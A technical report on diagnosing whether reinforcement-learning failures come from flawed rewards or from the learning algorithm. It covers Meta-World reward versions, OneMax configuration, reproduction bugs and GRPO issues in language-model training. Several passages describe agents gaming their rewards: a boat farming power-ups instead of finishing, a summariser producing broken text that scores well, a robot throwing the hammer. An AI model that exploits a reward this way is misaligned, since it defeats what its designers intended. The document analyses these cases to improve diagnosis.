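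RDA can also correct one fault in a reward and leave a worse one in place. Lee and colleagues print an early reward for the package task that gives a bonus of 8 for delivering the box, which ends the episode. A robot that stands behind the box and holds it just outside the target receives roughly 0.4 per step for its posture, its position and keeping the box still near the target. With γ = 0.98, as in these experiments, the discounted total is about 0.4/0.02 = 20, while delivering the box yields at most 9.1, including the other terms on the final step. A perfect learner would therefore never deliver it, just as the charger robot with a similar reward never docks.

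In the sample run printed with this reward, the robot pushed the box close to the target and then stayed pressed against it until the episode timed out. The run's log uses different names for some reward terms, so it may come from a slightly different version of the reward. GPT-5 noted that the robot hadn't succeeded but blamed imprecise placement, and its next revision mainly changed how the reward treated the hands. RDA's final policies delivered the package every time, so either a later revision removed the incentive to wait or the learner never exploited it. Comparing the two returns by hand takes a few minutes, while a full RDA search on one HumanoidBench task takes 240–360 GPU hours.

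Because RDA trains one policy on each candidate reward, a lucky run can also make a poor reward look good. On the package and charger tasks, raising the number of candidates per round from one to eight increased average success from 0.20 to 1.00. Some of that gain may come from better rewards and some from more attempts at training. Training eight agents on one unchanged reward would help separate the two effects.

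A system that can also change the learner avoids part of this problem. FARL, the automated designer described earlier, fixed its DoorKey agents by changing the learner. Eureka and RDA would have responded to the same failures by editing the reward, which didn't need to change.

### Which diagnostic advice rests on data

Published guides disagree about where to start. Ng checks the simulator first and then compares the human's cost with the controller's. Knox and colleagues check the reward before any training. Bista's book has separate debugging sections for DQN, actor-critic methods, SAC, MuZero and offline learning, so a reader who looks up their algorithm will start with the learner. But in the book's network-traffic example, Bista starts with the reward.

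Ng's comparison follows from logic, so it holds however common each kind of failure is. Irpan thinks, from experience, that bad local optima are much more common than reward hacking. Booth and colleagues have experimental support for their advice to write down one reward that defines the task and treat the reward used in training as a hyperparameter. An engineer who does this can keep scoring agents on the first reward while changing the second.

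The available counts don't show whether to check the task specification or the learning algorithm first, because each study examined only one side. Knox and colleagues and Booth and colleagues found many flawed rewards, and Nikanjam and colleagues found faults in implementations. For a fair comparison, researchers would give engineers failed runs with known faults of both kinds and measure how quickly they find the faults with each order of checks. Bouchoucha's test with 15 developers has a similar design, but it compares a tool with manual debugging, not two orders of checks.

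## Misattributed failures in games, robotics and control

Until somebody runs that comparison, the evidence about wrong diagnoses in real projects comes mostly from case reports. The most useful ones record what people believed before they found the cause. The *Q-Learning Lab* developers, for example, reported that they had mistaken an under-trained agent for a reward hacker. Many reports leave out the initial diagnosis, so readers have to infer the mistake.

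### Two versions of Meta-World's rewards

Meta-World is a set of 50 simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a drawer. Researchers use it to test methods that learn many tasks at once, scoring each method by its average success rate. A new set of reward functions (V2) later overwrote the original ones (V1), and papers then compared methods trained on different versions.

In *Meta-World+* (2025), McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues reran several methods on both versions with ten random seeds each. The table covers three ways of sharing a network between ten tasks. The published scores come from the 2024 paper that introduced MOORE.

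| Method | Published score | Rewards behind it | Rerun on V1 | Rerun on V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOORE | 88.7% | V2 | 61.4% | 83.2% |
| PaCo | 85.4% | V2 | 26.2% | 73.6% |
| Soft Modularization | 71.8% | V1 | 71.4% | 84.9% |

Soft Modularization has the lowest published score, 17 points behind MOORE. When the methods are compared on the same rewards, it comes first with both V1 and V2, although its lead on V2 is under two points. Changing the rewards from V1 to V2 raised its score by 13.5 points, so most of the published gap came from the rewards, not the methods. The rest came from MOORE scoring 5.5 points lower in the rerun than in its own paper.

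The results for all 50 tasks are less clear. MOORE leads by 12 points in the published scores, and the two methods are almost level in the main comparison on V2, at 65.3% and 65.8%. But a second table in the same paper lists MOORE at 72.0% on V2, which would put it about six points ahead.

The reward version also changed a comparison in meta-learning, where an agent adapts to new tasks after a few attempts. Two standard methods, MAML and RL², did about equally well with the V2 rewards. With the V1 rewards, MAML's score stayed the same, but RL²'s fell sharply, to the level in the original Meta-World paper. RL² takes past rewards as an input to its network, and McLean and colleagues think the large V1 rewards made this input hard to learn from. Someone who read only the original paper could have concluded that RL² was the weaker algorithm.

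The misattribution in these comparisons is inferred, because McLean and colleagues say that the mismatch led to incorrect conclusions about algorithms but don't quote those conclusions. Their evidence that the rewards matter is strong, because they changed the rewards and kept the methods the same.

It is harder to tell whether V1 specifies the wrong tasks or only makes the right ones hard to learn. In the pick-and-place task, success earns about 1,200 per step under V1 and 10 under V2, and V1's scale also varies more between tasks. Unequal scales are a problem for the learner, because the agent knows which task it is doing and a perfect learner could master each one whatever its scale. However, McLean and colleagues also report that optimising the V1 reward would never produce a high success rate on some tasks, which is a specification gap. Dividing each task's V1 reward by a constant to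 match V2's scale would help separate the two problems, because this leaves the task's optimal policy unchanged.

V2's success doesn't prove that its rewards are more faithful either. The designers wanted PPO to learn every task within 20 million steps, and they could add terms to a reward until it did. Booth and colleagues warn against tuning rewards to one learner in this way.

One mismatch remains unexplained. PCGrad, a method that adjusts conflicting updates from different tasks, has a published score of 90% on the ten tasks, but McLean and colleagues got only 70.5%. They note that Sodhani and colleagues had reported similarly low results in 2021. McLean and colleagues suspect that the original experiments used an early version of Meta-World, which is no longer available, so nobody can check. Their new release lets users select V1 or V2 by name.

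Missing details can cause the same confusion in games. Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex (2017), in *Implementing the Deep Q-Network*, set out to reproduce DQN's Atari results and found that the original paper omitted details such as the termination conditions. Someone who copied the algorithm perfectly but ended episodes differently would be training on a different task, and might look for a nonexistent bug in the learner. This too is an inference, not a documented misdiagnosis.

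### Three explanations for one stalled agent

In OneMax, a search algorithm has to find a hidden string of n bits, and each guess scores one point per correct bit. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, trained DDQN to control a genetic algorithm on this problem. At each step, the agent picks a number λ. The genetic algorithm makes λ mutated copies of its best guess, then up to λ mixtures of that guess and the best copy, and evaluates them. A higher λ means more evaluations per step but makes each step more likely to improve the guess.

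The aim is to find the string with as few evaluations as possible. The reward for each step is the gain in score minus the number of evaluations. According to theory, a good choice is λ = √(n/(n − f)), where f is the current score, so λ should rise as the search nears its end.

For n = 100, a version of this policy restricted to powers of two needs 593 evaluations on average, and a near-optimal policy needs 531. DDQN improved at first, then got worse and settled on λ = 1 almost everywhere. Even the best policy from its training runs needed 644. Nguyen and colleagues explained this in three different ways:

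1. **The scale of the reward.** They first blamed the wide range of evaluation costs and divided the reward by n. The best policy then needed 584 evaluations, but training still deteriorated.
2. **Exploration.** They next concluded that the agent was exploring too little, and tried random actions on 20% to 50% of steps. With the original reward, at most 10% of the policies they tested during training came close to the theoretical policy's runtime. Subtracting 3 from every reward worked much better and brought the best policy down to 542.
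3. **The discount factor.** In a follow-up, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, point out that γ = 0.99 gives an effective horizon of about 100 steps, while a good run with n = 100 takes about 150. Raising γ to 1, with the original reward, brought the best policy down to 550.

Their explanation is that the subtraction makes the learner optimistic. The network's estimates start near zero. Subtracting 3 per step lowers the true values by up to 3/(1 − 0.99) = 300, so every untried action looks better than it is. Trying an action lowers its estimate, so the agent tries the untried ones next. In this way, a change to the reward can fix an exploration failure. The explanation fits Wiewiora's proof that some reward changes are equivalent to changing a learner's starting values.

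However, the subtraction also changes the task. Suppose that one bit out of 100 is still wrong. If a step with a given λ costs c evaluations and finishes the search with probability p, repeating it until the end has the value

V = −(c − p) / [1 − γ(1 − p)].

The costs and probabilities below follow from the published description of the genetic algorithm. Of the available settings, λ = 8 is closest to the theoretical choice of 10.

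| With one wrong bit left | λ = 1 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations per step | 1 | about 13 |
| Chance of finishing per step | 0.58% | 15% |
| Average evaluations to finish | 171 | 87 |
| Value at γ = 1 | −170 | −86 |
| Value at γ = 0.99 | −63 | −81 |
| Value at γ = 0.99 with 3 subtracted per step | −253 | −100 |

With λ = 1, the search takes twice as many evaluations, but many of them come so late that discounting gives them little weight. At γ = 0.99, λ = 1 is therefore the best of the available settings. The agent was right to choose it in this state, and the fault was in the discount factor, which is part of the specification. Subtracting 3 from the reward at each step penalises slow searches enough to make λ = 8 better again.

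This would explain why random actions didn't help, since even perfect exploration would lead back to λ = 1. It could also explain why the agent got worse with training, because a learner that gets closer to the discounted optimum uses more evaluations. In the follow-up, combining an automatically chosen shift with γ = 1 gave worse training than either change alone. That also makes sense if the shift had been compensating for the discount factor, although Nguyen and colleagues suspect it made the network's updates unstable.

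Nguyen and colleagues argue in an appendix that the subtraction leaves the optimal policy unchanged. As with the per-step bonus discussed earlier, this is true if all episodes are the same length or never end, but in this task a better policy ends the episode sooner.

The calculation covers only one state, so exploration may still have been part of the problem. Two tests could settle this. The first is to find the optimal policy at γ = 0.99 by value iteration, which is feasible because there are only 101 possible scores when n = 100 and seven settings of λ. The second is to subtract 300 instead of 3 on the final step. Every policy would then lose the same discounted total, so any remaining improvement must come from easier learning.

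PPO's failure on the same problem is easier to diagnose. With the original reward and γ = 1, its best policy for n = 100 still needed 664 evaluations, while DDQN's needed 550. Both algorithms had the same task, so PPO's shortfall was a learning failure.

### Bugs that took months to find

*Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (Rahtz, 2018) describes rebuilding a system that learns from human preferences. One network learns to predict which of two video clips a person would prefer, and its output serves as the reward for a reinforcement learning agent. Rahtz expected the project to take three months, but it took about eight.

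| Symptom | Cause | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs failed | Errors in normalising the rewards and pixels | A couple of months of searching |
| The program slowly lost speed | A multithreading bug | Rahtz ignored the symptom for several months |
| The simplest task stopped training successfully | The settings worked in only one run out of three | Three reruns of the job that had originally worked |

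Rahtz had "all sorts of ideas" about the failed training runs but doesn't list them, so we can't tell from his account whether he first suspected the task or the learner. The preference network's accuracy looked fine, which wrongly suggested that the cause was elsewhere. Accuracy can miss a fault in the rewards because it depends only on which clip gets the higher total predicted reward. If a bug adds 5 to every predicted reward, two clips of equal length keep their order and the accuracy stays the same. But the agent now gains from making episodes last longer, so its task may have changed.

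Giving the network the difference between successive video frames helped far more than Rahtz expected in such a simple environment. He worked out that subtracting the frames had set the background to zero, which led him to the normalisation. If he had kept the new inputs without investigating why they helped, he might have concluded that the original observations lacked information about movement.

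Another bug shows that a correct fix can make training fail. The preference network processes the two clips with identical copies of itself. Rahtz found that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, was switching off different parts in each copy. When he made the copies match, training stopped working completely for reasons he doesn't explain, though the network's accuracy looked the same. Someone who judged the fix only by the training result would have put the bug back.

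The settings that worked one time in three are a simpler case. Rahtz had believed they were fine because a run had succeeded. When later runs failed, he might have blamed his recent code changes, but his cloud service had archived the original job, so he could rerun the same code. The test was easy to run and the evidence is good, although three runs give only a rough estimate of the success rate.

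Irpan had a similar experience with Normalized Advantage Function, the algorithm behind the HalfCheetah that travelled on its back. He expected to reproduce its published results in two or three weeks, but it took six because of several bugs, even though he could ask the paper's first author for help. He had already fixed those bugs when three of his ten Pendulum runs failed. Rahtz advises anyone building a larger system to use an existing implementation of the learning algorithm. Otherwise, when the system fails, they won't know whether the bug is in the algorithm or elsewhere. Even an existing implementation can contain undocumented details that matter, as the work on PPO's code showed.

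### Local optimum or bad reward?

People often retell Irpan's examples as evidence about bad rewards or bad exploration. He diagnoses each one, but the evidence isn't always enough to support his diagnosis.

| Behaviour | Irpan's diagnosis | Does the evidence support it? |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah travels on its back | Local optimum | Probably, but he gives no speeds to compare |
| A simulated arm spins instead of reaching its target | Local optimum | Yes |
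| A boat collects power-ups instead of finishing a race | Bad reward | Yes |
| A model writes broken summaries that score well | Bad reward | Yes |
| A robot hand punches a nail instead of hammering it | Bad reward | Yes, if the story is accurate |
| An arm tips a block over instead of lifting it | Bad reward | Not by itself |
| An agent walks out of a room at once | Bad reward | Not by itself |

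HalfCheetah's reward is forward speed, so showing that an upright robot runs faster would be enough to attribute the failure to the learning algorithm. Training logs could test Irpan's guess about how the robot ended up running on its back.

The spinning arm is a clearer case. Its reward falls as the distance to the target and the effort used increase. Irpan also shows a trained arm that reaches the target. That arm must earn more than one that spins past the target at full speed, so the reward favours the right behaviour and the learner failed to find it.

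In the boat race, collecting power-ups scores more points than finishing, so the reward ranks the two behaviours the wrong way round. In the summary case, a team trained a model directly on ROUGE, an automatic score for summaries. It got the highest ROUGE score of the models they compared, but one printed example breaks off into fragments such as "In. . . And." The team ended up using a different model. In both cases a bad result outscored a better one, so nobody had to find the optimal policy to see that the reward was wrong.

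In a second-hand account, a robot was supposed to drive in a nail with a hammer. The first reward measured only how far the nail went in, so punching it all the way in earned as much as using the hammer. The designers then added a reward for picking up the hammer, and the robot picked it up and threw it at the nail. Reading the two rewards is enough to see that both left out part of what the designers wanted.

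The block is harder to diagnose because Irpan's description doesn't specify whether the reward keeps growing with height. Suppose the block is 4 centimetres wide. Tipping it over raises its bottom face by at most 4 centimetres, while lifting it can raise the face much further. If the reward keeps growing with height, lifting earns more, so tipping is a local optimum that a better learner could escape. If the reward stops growing at 4 centimetres or less, tipping may earn as much as lifting, and the reward is at fault.

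The agent that leaves the room raises the same problem. Leaving gives a return of 0. If the reward for reaching the goal is 10 and the penalties on the best route total 4, the net return is 6, so leaving is a learning failure. If the penalties total 12, leaving is optimal and the reward is wrong. Irpan writes that positive reward was "too hard to achieve", which could describe either situation. Moving the agent to the goal by hand along a route and adding up the rewards could help, since a positive total would prove that leaving isn't optimal.

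### Which failures get published

A well-documented case can show that a mistake happens and which test exposed it, but not how common the mistake is. Irpan writes that it is easy to tell a story about a positive result but hard to tell one about a negative result, even though researchers run into negative results most often.

Some failures are also much more fun to share than others, and a video of an agent that never learns the task is dull. Irpan was annoyed by the original post about the boat race because its point seemed obvious, then realised that it had the most compelling video of a misspecified reward. Several presentations have since used the video.

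Selective publication could greatly distort the record of failures. Suppose that bad rewards cause 10 of 100 failures and the learning algorithm causes the other 90. If engineers publish half of the reward failures and one in 30 of the algorithm failures, readers see five of the first and three of the second. They would conclude that rewards cause most failures, although the true share is 10%.

Published cases also tend to end with a fix, which leaves out the failures that nobody could explain. The last change before success tends to get the credit, whether or not it caused the success. With settings like Rahtz's, which worked in one run out of three, a run after a useless edit would still have a one-in-three chance of succeeding.

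Hindsight also affects accounts of the first diagnosis, since few people remember exactly what they suspected months earlier. Rahtz kept a log of his current hypotheses, the question each run was meant to answer and the result. If more engineers published such logs, including those from abandoned projects, researchers could count how often the first explanation was wrong.

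## Misattributed failures in training language models

Language models are useful for studying misattribution because many groups train the same few open models with the same algorithm and publish conflicting explanations of the results. Much of this work uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers. Some disputes concern successes, where researchers credited the reward with an improvement it may not have caused.

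The usual algorithm is GRPO, which reinforces the sampled answers to a question that earn more than the group's average. If rᵢ is the reward for answer i, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise, every token (a word or piece of a word) in that answer receives the same advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

where the mean and standard deviation cover the group. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update then maximises the average over the group of

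(1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ min[ρᵢₜAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ],

where |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in the answer. The ratio ρᵢₜ is a token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability further once the ratio has moved by more than ε, often 0.2. Some versions also penalise the model for drifting away from its starting point.

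### Longer answers and the length bias

When DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model with reinforcement learning, the model's answers grew steadily longer. Many researchers took this as a sign of emerging reasoning skills, such as checking its own work. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, trace part of the growth to the factor 1/|oᵢ| in the training objective, where |oᵢ| is the length of an answer in tokens.

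The standard gradient of the expected reward is

E[(r − b) Σₜ ∇log π(oₜ)],

where b is a baseline, such as the group's average reward, that doesn't change the expected gradient. Nothing in this formula divides by length. GRPO multiplies each answer's term by 1/|o|, so (leaving aside clipping and the standard deviation) it follows the gradient of a different reward, (r − b)/|o|, with b held fixed. With b = 0.25, this gives:

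| Answer | Reward from the checker | Reward GRPO in effect pursues |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 tokens | 1 | 0.0075 |
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 1 | 0.00075 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | 0 | −0.00025 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | 0 | −0.0025 |

The checker gives all wrong answers the same score, but the update favors long wrong answers over short ones, and short correct answers over long ones. The fault is in the learning algorithm, because the reward is specified correctly.

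Liu and colleagues' corrected version, Dr. GRPO, drops the division by length. It also drops the division by the standard deviation, which had given extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. With that division, a question with one correct answer in eight gets about 1.5 times the weight of a question with four correct answers.

"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training" compares GRPO with Dr. GRPO, a version that corrects GRPO's length bias, by training a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on competition mathematics. Answers grew longer under both while the reward was rising. Once the reward levelled off, GRPO's answers kept growing and Dr. GRPO's did not. On five benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter, with no loss of accuracy. Since answers also grew under Dr. GRPO, the bias explains only some of the growth.

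Liu and colleagues also doubt that self-checking emerged in training. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model that R1-Zero started from, already wrote "Aha" and "wait" in its solutions, and the trained model wasn't necessarily more accurate when it checked its own work.

Later papers disagree about how large the bias is. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) compares two supervised methods and finds longer outputs from the one that also trains on incorrect answers, as the derivation predicts. *R²PO* (2026) reports that wrong answers averaged 295 tokens under GRPO, 5% more than the 281 for a reference model, while correct answers stayed at 212. The 5% increase was measured on the wrong answers to only 100 problems. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias is "not very significant" in GRPO, because the effects of correct and incorrect answers roughly balance, but that it matters more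 in a related algorithm, GSPO.

Switching from GRPO to PPO might not have exposed the problem. PPO's formula doesn't divide by answer length, but Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source PPO programs they list do. An engineer who saw answers grow under both algorithms could reasonably, but wrongly, have concluded that the task required longer reasoning. A better test is to plot the lengths of correct and wrong answers separately, then rerun training with a constant in place of the answer length, |oᵢ|.

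### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, changing only the reward between runs. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 math problems. The table shows the improvement after 300 training steps.

| An answer earns 1 if | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| It is correct | 29.1 |
| It matches the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
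| It matches a label known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| It contains a boxed expression | 13.8 |

Somebody who had run only the fourth experiment, and believed that the reward measured correctness, would have had no reason to doubt it.

Rewarding answers that matched the wrong labels could still reinforce mostly sound reasoning, because the labels were answers the model itself often gave and, Shao and colleagues suggest, many were close to correct. The gains from coin-toss rewards are harder to explain. The model may already get most answers right, but GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so the tosses penalise correct answers as often as they reward them.

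The effect of each reward depends on the model. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the random one. The two OLMo2 models improved significantly only when rewarded for correct answers. Llama models gained little or got worse with the random and wrong-label rewards.

Changing the prompt, without any training, also produced much of the improvement. Liu and colleagues found that the same Qwen model's score on this benchmark rose from 50.6% to 69.0% when they gave it the bare question without the standard prompt template. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a blog post by the *Spurious Rewards* team, reports a 19.4% improvement from a prompt unrelated to mathematics. Training on coin-toss rewards brought the model to about 71%, so it may mostly have undone the harm from an unsuitable prompt.

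### Why coin tosses might help

Shao and colleagues point to clipping. Under random rewards, a token's advantage is positive as often as negative, so the pushes on it cancel on average. Clipping upsets this balance in two cases:

1. If the token's probability has risen by more than 20%, clipping blocks further upward pushes and leaves the downward ones.
2. If it has fallen by more than 20%, clipping blocks further downward pushes and leaves the upward ones.

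For a token that starts at a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and their effects roughly balance. For a token that starts at 0.85, the limits are 0.68 and 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so its probability can never reach the upper limit, and the net push is upwards. Random rewards therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

This model often writes Python code in its solutions, although it cannot run it. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of the answers without code. (A table in the same paper gives 35.0% for answers without code, but only 28.0% is consistent with the overall score of 49.4%.) Training on random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%.

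To test whether using code contributed to the gain, Shao and colleagues made the untrained model begin every answer by proposing to use Python. Its score rose by 15.0 points. The same opening lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points, so strengthening a habit helps only if the habit is useful. Using code more often can't explain the whole gain from coin tosses. If every answer had used code and their accuracy had stayed at 60.9%, the score would have risen by only 11.5 points.

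Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that the Qwen model had memorised the MATH-500 benchmark. They showed it the first 60% of each problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases, and gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, the Qwen model completed none of the problems word for word and answered 2% correctly. On their account, clipping makes the model more likely to give answers it has already memorised.

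Wu and colleagues then generated five- and ten-step arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved performance on these problems, while random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain.

The memorisation test is strong evidence that the benchmark had leaked into the model's training data. The arithmetic experiment is weaker evidence that the leak caused the gains, because it changed several things at once. The problems were long calculations with decimal answers, and the correct reward gave partial credit for being close:

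r = 1 − 0.5 min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 min(|a − b|/|b|, 1),

where a is the model's answer and b the right one (a small constant in the second denominator prevents division by zero). A habit such as writing code might also help less with these problems than with MATH-500. Shao and colleagues' own results on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, fit the memorisation account better. Rewards other than the correct one changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. With only 30 problems in the set, 4.5 points is between one and two problems.

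Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject both explanations. In their runs, Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved on random rewards without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Shao and colleagues had found no robust gain without clipping, though their runs without it varied greatly with the random seed. Chen and colleagues calculate that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping, and conclude that clipping can't provide a useful signal. The size difference doesn't settle this, because under random rewards the ordinary part points in a different direction at each update and mostly cancels out, while a bias accumulates. If the whole clipping effect pointed one way, its total would match that of the ordinary part after roughly 17², or about 290, updates.

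Chen and colleagues also saw gains in models from outside the Qwen-Math family, including a version of Llama distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and argue that strong models benefit most. Suppose n of G answers are correct. With a correct reward, those answers' rewards would exceed the average by a total of n(G − n)/G, and random rewards remove that amount on average. With 16 answers, the loss is 4 if 8 are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. Stronger models therefore lose less, which could explain why their training is steadier. But the average remaining signal is zero in both cases, so the smaller loss doesn't explain why any model improves. The distilled Llama isn't a clean test of memorisation, since Chen and colleagues describe both its base model and its teacher as contaminated on MATH-500.

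Shao and colleagues revised their paper in February 2026 and kept clipping as the explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints of the same OLMo-2 model, taken at slightly different points in its original training, on identical stored answers with identical random rewards, and the results differed. Lucky rewards for correct answers can't explain the difference, because both checkpoints received the same rewards. *Checking the Checkers* considers the dispute unresolved, since the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

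### Adding a random-reward control

An engineer can guard against this without knowing which mechanism is right. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends a spurious reward as a diagnostic control. The engineer repeats the run with the same model, questions, prompt and number of steps, but replaces the checker with a coin toss.

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards as a control raises its score by 21.4 points, and training it with the real reward raises it by 29.1. Only the difference of 7.7 points is evidence that the content of the reward mattered, and even that assumes the two effects add up. If the control gains nothing, as with OLMo2, the improvement under the real reward is much better evidence that the checker works. The control needs several seeds because random rewards produce erratic runs. Testing the untrained model with a few different prompts is also useful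 and takes far less compute than training.

The coin-toss reward is also an extreme case of a bad reward producing a good result. Like a reward of zero everywhere, it makes every policy optimal, including one that always answers "7". The trained model scored about 71% because of what it had learned before and how the algorithm happened to update it.

The control would also help when comparing algorithms. Suppose a new method raises the score by 20 points with an easily computed reward based on the model's own confidence. If rewards assigned by coin toss raise the same model's score as much, we learn little about the new reward from the result. Shao and colleagues tested two published methods of this general kind, one using majority votes and the other training on a single example. Both worked consistently on Qwen models but often failed on others.

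### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Training runs sometimes improve for a while and then collapse. In 2025, researchers traced some of these collapses to rounding errors, although practitioners usually suspect the learning rate, the clipping limit or the algorithm itself.

RLVR systems typically use one program to sample answers quickly and another to compute the updates. Both use the same model weights, but they do the arithmetic in different orders, so rounding can give the same token slightly different probabilities. GRPO doesn't correct for this, so its update averages over answers from the sampler's policy, μ, instead of the trainer's policy, π. Weighting each answer by the ratio π/μ would correct this in principle, but the ratio can become very noisy for long answers.

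Many systems use a 16-bit number format called BF16, which stores 7 binary digits after the leading 1. It can represent 1 and 1.0078 but nothing in between. Adding 0.003 to 1 twice, with rounding each time, leaves 1. Adding the two small numbers together first gives 1.006, which rounds to 1.0078. FP16, another 16-bit format, stores 10 digits after the leading 1 and gives 1.0059 in either order. Real programs keep running totals in higher precision, but they still round between operations.

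Small differences add up over a long answer. If the two programs' probabilities differ by about 1% per token, independently and in either direction, the probability of a 1,000-token answer will typically differ by a factor of about 1.4. For 10,000 tokens, the factor is about 2.7.

*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) proposes switching from BF16 to FP16 to fix the mismatch. The switch is a good diagnostic experiment because it doesn't change the questions, the checker or the update formula. If a run that collapses in BF16 stays stable in FP16 over several seeds, the reward can't be the whole cause. The fault is then in the learner's implementation, even if a lower learning rate would also have prevented the collapse.

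FP16 covers a much narrower range of numbers than BF16, with a maximum of 65,504, so large values can overflow and small gradients can become zero unless the program rescales them. Switching to FP16 also makes the gradients more precise, so a stable run doesn't prove that the disagreement between the programs caused the earlier failure. A more direct check is to pass the same answers through both programs before any update and compare the token probabilities, whose ratio should be 1 for every token.

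Rounding is only one cause of collapse. When Chen and colleagues trained the distilled Llama on random rewards without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps. Around step 150, the gradients exploded and the score fell sharply. Their run with clipping didn't collapse, so the lack of clipping is a more likely cause of this collapse than rounding.

### A reward with the wrong sign

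*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) reports a coding error that flipped the sign of the reward. The model learned to write the kind of text that people had rated worst.

This is a specification fault under the rule that classifies a failure by the location of the bug. The optimal policy for the reward as coded produces the worst-rated text, and a better learner would have reached that policy sooner. If the stray minus sign had been in the optimiser, so that each update moved towards lower values of a correct reward, the text might have looked the same, but the fault would have been in the algorithm.

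An engineer can tell a flipped reward from a flipped update by logging the rewards that the learner receives. As the text gets worse, the logged reward rises if the reward is flipped and falls if the update is flipped. The engineer can also catch a flipped reward before training by scoring one text that people liked and one that they disliked.

Wu and colleagues made the same change deliberately, giving wrong answers a reward of 1 and right answers 0. In GRPO this exactly reverses every advantage. Performance on their new arithmetic problems collapsed quickly. A flipped sign is therefore easier to notice than a random reward, at least if somebody looks at the outputs during the run.

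### One engineer's record of failures

Some practitioners suspect that failures blamed on the reinforcement learning algorithm almost always have another cause. Verma's book on small-scale training gives this view some support. One chapter is called "Six Non-Algorithm Failures", and the book's guide to symptoms mostly starts with checks on things other than the algorithm. If the reward is stuck at zero, the first checks include the program that extracts the answers. If results don't reproduce, the guide starts with the size of the test set and the sampling settings.

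Two of Verma's projects fit the view less well. The first was an agent that answered questions with a search engine. At step 30 its entropy collapsed, meaning its outputs lost nearly all their variety. Verma tried five versions. The second and third had the opposite problem, with entropy growing out of control. The fourth raised the upper clipping limit, which wasn't enough by itself. The fifth used a different clipping method, Clip-Cov, and entropy fluctuated less. This change to the update rule evidently helped, so the algorithm is at least a plausible cause.

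The second project trained a model with 14 billion parameters to fix bugs in whole software projects. The first run collapsed, and Verma used five more runs to make training stable. The model then trained without collapsing but still didn't learn. Verma concluded that a model of this size couldn't fix such bugs, and switched to distillation, in which a stronger model guides the training. An engineer who had stopped at the collapse would have blamed only instability.

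Part of the disagreement is about what "the algorithm" means. If it means GRPO's formula, then a model that is too small, a masking bug and a rounding error are not failures of the algorithm. Under this report's definitions, the learning algorithm includes the network and the implementation, so all three are learning failures. Someone could therefore accept all of Verma's diagnoses and still attribute many of the failures to the learning algorithm.

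The book also can't show how often each cause occurs, because it describes one author's small-scale projects and Verma organised it around the runs that broke. Large laboratories may see a different mix of faults, since projects with small budgets tend to use compressed number formats and small models, both of which can cause failures of their own.
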